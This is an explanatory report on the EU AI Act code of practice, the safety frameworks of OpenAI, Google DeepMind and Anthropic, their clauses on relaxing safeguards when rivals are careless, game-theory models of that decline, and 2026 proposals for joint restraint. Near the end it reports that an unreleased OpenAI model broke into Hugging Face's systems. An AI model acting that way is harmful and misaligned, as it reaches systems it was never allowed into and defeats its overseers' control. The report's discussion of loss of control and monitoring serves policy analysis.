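### Drafting the code of practice

The Act required a code of practice by 2 May 2025. Independent experts led the drafting, and nearly 1,000 people from companies, universities, civil society and governments could comment. The experts published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025. They published the final version on 10 July, ten weeks late. The duties that the code explains began to apply on 2 August.

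The first draft listed six kinds of systemic risk, including large-scale discrimination and the use of AI to automate AI research. The third draft required every company to assess only four: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control over a model. Discrimination moved to a list of further risks for companies to consider. Some members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act objected that this made protecting fundamental rights voluntary. The final code kept the four required categories, and OpenAI uses the same four in its *Frontier Governance Framework*.

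The number of safety commitments fell from 16 in the third draft to 10 in the final code. Drafters can merge commitments, so the lower count does not prove that the code became weaker.

People began using the drafts before they were final. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* shows what an imaginary company's policy might look like. METR took most of it from the third draft and some of the rest from its own survey of existing company policies. A company that copied the example would have been following rules based partly on other companies' policies.

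The final code strengthens this circle. METR (2025) notes that signatories commit to "adopting a state-of-the-art Safety and Security Framework". If one company finds a better safeguard, the others may have to improve theirs. But what counts as state of the art depends partly on what companies do. If they all became less careful, the standard could fall too, though the fixed parts of the code limit how far.

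Signing is voluntary, but a company that refuses must show another way that it meets the Act's requirements. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

### What the companies promise if a rival is less careful

Safeguards cost money and can make a model less useful. They also protect the public less if an attacker can use another company's model. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all give this as a reason to take rivals into account, but each does so differently.

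Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), if another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" that it requires for the capability in question. It must first rigorously confirm that the release has happened and judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly, and it must keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer" and share information to back this up.

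Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause when OpenAI introduced it, including from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. Coggins and colleagues (2025) examined what the framework requires and what it merely permits, and reached the broader criticism in their title, *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices*. If they are right, OpenAI could weaken its safeguards without using the clause about rivals.

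Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, in force since April 2026, considers rivals' models in its ordinary risk assessment. If other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low". Google DeepMind may also consider its protection against model theft adequate if it matches or exceeds "the level of security applied to other models" with similar capabilities or risks. OpenAI must keep stronger protections than the careless rival, whereas Google DeepMind need only match the security of other models, and this provision does not require it to announce that it has done so.

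Anthropic used to have a clause much like OpenAI's. In a footnote to its May 2025 policy, the company said that if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection, "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". If it did, it would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. The version in force since July 2026 separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The policy says of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic still plans to keep at least its existing protection against people who want help making chemical or biological weapons.

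The new policy also has commitments that depend on competitors, mostly for models that could replace Anthropic's own researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress. If all competitors with such models can make a strong case that they have contained the risk, Anthropic will match or exceed their protection and delay its own work until it can. If Anthropic has a clear lead, it will delay until it can make that case itself or until it loses the lead.

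| Company | Condition | Response |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards | May lower its own, but must stay more protective than the rival |
| Google DeepMind | Similar public models have weak safeguards | May judge that its own release adds little risk, and may accept matching security |
| Anthropic | All rivals with highly capable models have strong safeguards | Must match or exceed them |
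| Anthropic | No rival will soon have such a model | Must delay until it can make a strong case for safety, while its lead lasts |

Nothing in Anthropic's commitments requires it to wait when two companies are level and neither has strong safeguards, because neither condition holds. The company has clarified that it remains free to pause in any circumstances, but this is much weaker than its original promise. The news site Semafor quotes an executive as saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". A critical essay, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders think the company has broken its word.

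The change is also in tension with the commitments made in Seoul, where companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below an intolerable level. Each company sets its own level, so it is hard to prove that any of them has broken that promise.

### Other changes in 2025 and 2026

The companies have revised their frameworks often, and in both directions.

| Date | Company | Change |
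|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Google DeepMind | Second version, which it linked to the Seoul commitments |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Added the clause about rivals and removed persuasion |
| May 2025 | Anthropic | Stopped requiring one of its security standards to protect against sophisticated insiders |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind | Third version, with more detail on how it assesses risk |
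| February 2026 | Anthropic | Dropped the commitment to pause and added regular public reports on risk |
| April 2026 | Google DeepMind | Added lower thresholds for significant but less severe risks |
| April 2026 | Anthropic | Let its outside trust request external reviews and approve the reviewers |
| July 2026 | Anthropic | Required full risk reports to go to at least 200 employees, instead of all regular staff |

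In August 2026, OpenAI was rewriting its *Preparedness Framework*, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. It was still applying the existing version on 1 September, when *Path to Astra* announced the first OpenAI model to reach the company's highest danger level for cyberattacks.

Competition may not explain every relaxation of a safeguard. Anthropic's stated reason for its May 2025 change was that the dangers in question did not depend much on an insider stealing the model. A review of the latest Google DeepMind policy, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, describes it as an improvement overall but notes that it still relies on the company's own judgement, with little outside accountability. Outsiders therefore often can't tell whether a company relaxed a safeguard because of new evidence, a rival or the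 cost.

### How two careful companies could both relax

Suppose companies A and B each decide whether to keep or relax a safeguard. Each cell of the table gives A's points first and B's second.

| | B keeps it | B relaxes it |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps it | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A relaxes it | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Unlike the two countries with tariffs, neither company gains by cheating, because each gets its best payoff, 4, when both keep the safeguard. A company that keeps it alone gets 0, because it loses customers without making the public much safer. A company that relaxes it gets 3 if the other keeps it and 2 if the other relaxes it too. If q is the chance that B keeps the safeguard, A expects 4q from keeping it and 3q + 2(1 − q), or 2 + q, from relaxing it. A therefore keeps it only if q is above two-thirds.

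If A thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that B won't keep its safeguard, A relaxes its own. B sees this and relaxes too, which seems to confirm A's suspicion. Each company now gets 2 points instead of 4, and neither would gain by restoring its safeguard alone. Neither company wanted or aimed for this outcome.

The decline can also be gradual. Suppose companies A and B both start with safeguards worth 100 on some scale, and take turns reviewing their own. Each wants to match the other, but underestimates the other's safeguards by 5 points because some of them are secret. At the first review, A thinks B is at 95 and comes down to 95. B then thinks A is at 90 and comes down to 90.

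| Rule | A after ten reviews | B after ten reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Match the rival | 55 | 50 |
| Stay 2 points above the rival | 73 | 70 |
| Stay 5 points above the rival | 100 | 100 |

OpenAI's requirement to stay more protective than the rival would slow such a decline, but would stop it only if the margin of extra protection were at least as large as the error in estimating the rival's safeguards. The requirement to rigorously confirm the rival's behaviour addresses that error. If both companies knew each other's safeguards exactly, neither would have had a reason to weaken its own first.

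A careless third company could also lead A and B to weaken their safeguards. Suppose C releases a similar model with safeguards worth 40. Under a clause like OpenAI's, A and B could each lower theirs to 41 and still be more protective than C. The only real obstacle would be the condition that the change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Each company might judge that its own contribution is small because attackers can already use C's model, even if the two contributions together are not small. The people who bear the added risk have no part in either decision.

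Several changes to the clauses would help:

- An independent body could check the safeguards, including the secret ones, so that companies did not have to guess.
- Any relaxation could expire on a fixed date that all companies share, which would spare each of them from having to go first when restoring a safeguard.
- A law could set a minimum that applies whatever rivals do. If A knew that B had to keep the safeguard, q would be close to 1.

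Anthropic's promise to match careful rivals helps keep safeguards strong once they are strong across the industry. It does less to restore them after a general decline, because it takes effect only when rivals already have strong safeguards.

### Whether this has happened

Nobody has documented such a spiral. OpenAI would have to announce any use of its clause, and no such announcement is on record. Anthropic wrote in its July 2026 policy that the situation it feared, in which careful developers pause while careless ones set the pace, "has not yet arisen". Evidence about Google DeepMind would be harder to find, because it can take rivals into account within an ordinary risk assessment.

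Anthropic gave up a commitment because it expected rivals to behave badly. This is documented, and it resembles the models in which parties vote to protect themselves in the next negotiation. But a weaker promise does not show that the company weakened the safeguards it was using.

However, OpenAI paused training for two weeks in August 2026, after another of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face and while Astra was possibly at a critical level for cyberattacks. It also put its largest planned training run of that kind on hold and tightened its safeguards. It did all this without waiting for its rivals. One pause after a serious incident is limited evidence, but it shows that competition does not always prevent a company from slowing down alone.

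### Attempts at joint restraint in 2026

By early December 2026, attempts to slow AI development together had produced many proposals and some diplomatic promises, but no binding limit.

In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. This is a smaller request than an immediate pause.

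In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown, with support from Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, proposes a law that would require the leading companies to assess risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators on their premises. The government could block dangerous training. A company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build its successor. Amodei opposes a general pause.

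David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December, meaning that established companies want rules that will keep out their competitors. The charge has some merit for testing and risk assessments, which cost a small company a larger share of its budget. But Amodei aimed the plan at the leading companies, so the effect on smaller ones would depend on which companies the law covered.

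The waiting period is harder to judge. Suppose one company is four months ahead of another and the law makes each wait three months when it reaches the same point. The leader stays four months ahead of that company, but a foreign rival that was also four months behind and isn't bound by the law would now be only one month behind. American companies therefore have a selfish reason to want other countries to join, as well as a reason based on safety. None of this reveals Amodei's motives, since a rule can benefit the company that proposes it and still make the public safer.

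On 30 November, OpenAI made its own proposal. Altman wrote that "We need limits on how smart superintelligence can get relative to people", and that the limits could rise as safety measures and human abilities improved. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* reports that developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each new threshold of capability, starting with proof that they can monitor what their systems do. OpenAI wants common rules so that careful companies do not suffer commercially, which is the problem A and B face in the example. It also suggests measuring progress partly by *perplexity*, a score for how well a model predicts text, but accepts that this cannot show whether people can control the model.

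Like the 10^25 rule, a threshold based on perplexity would rely on something fairly easy to measure but only indirectly related to danger. Negotiators may settle on a number because they can all check it, and then find that it has less and less to do with the risk.

On the same day as OpenAI made its proposal, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain wants to use its 2027 G20 presidency to secure a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. Business Quarter reported in December that Burnham wanted international principles to come before a British AI law, although a parliamentary committee had called for such a law in September. If every country waits for the principles, national laws will be late. If Britain legislates first, it may influence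 the principles, as California and the EU have influenced company policies, but it risks having to rewrite its law.

The most concrete international results have come from talks between the United States and China. After a summit in September 2026, the US announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. The two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", but he did not describe any. According to the Chinese account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Voice of America reported that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but neither government put this in a written statement. The two sides have no common text to consult if they later disagree about what they promised in Shenzhen.
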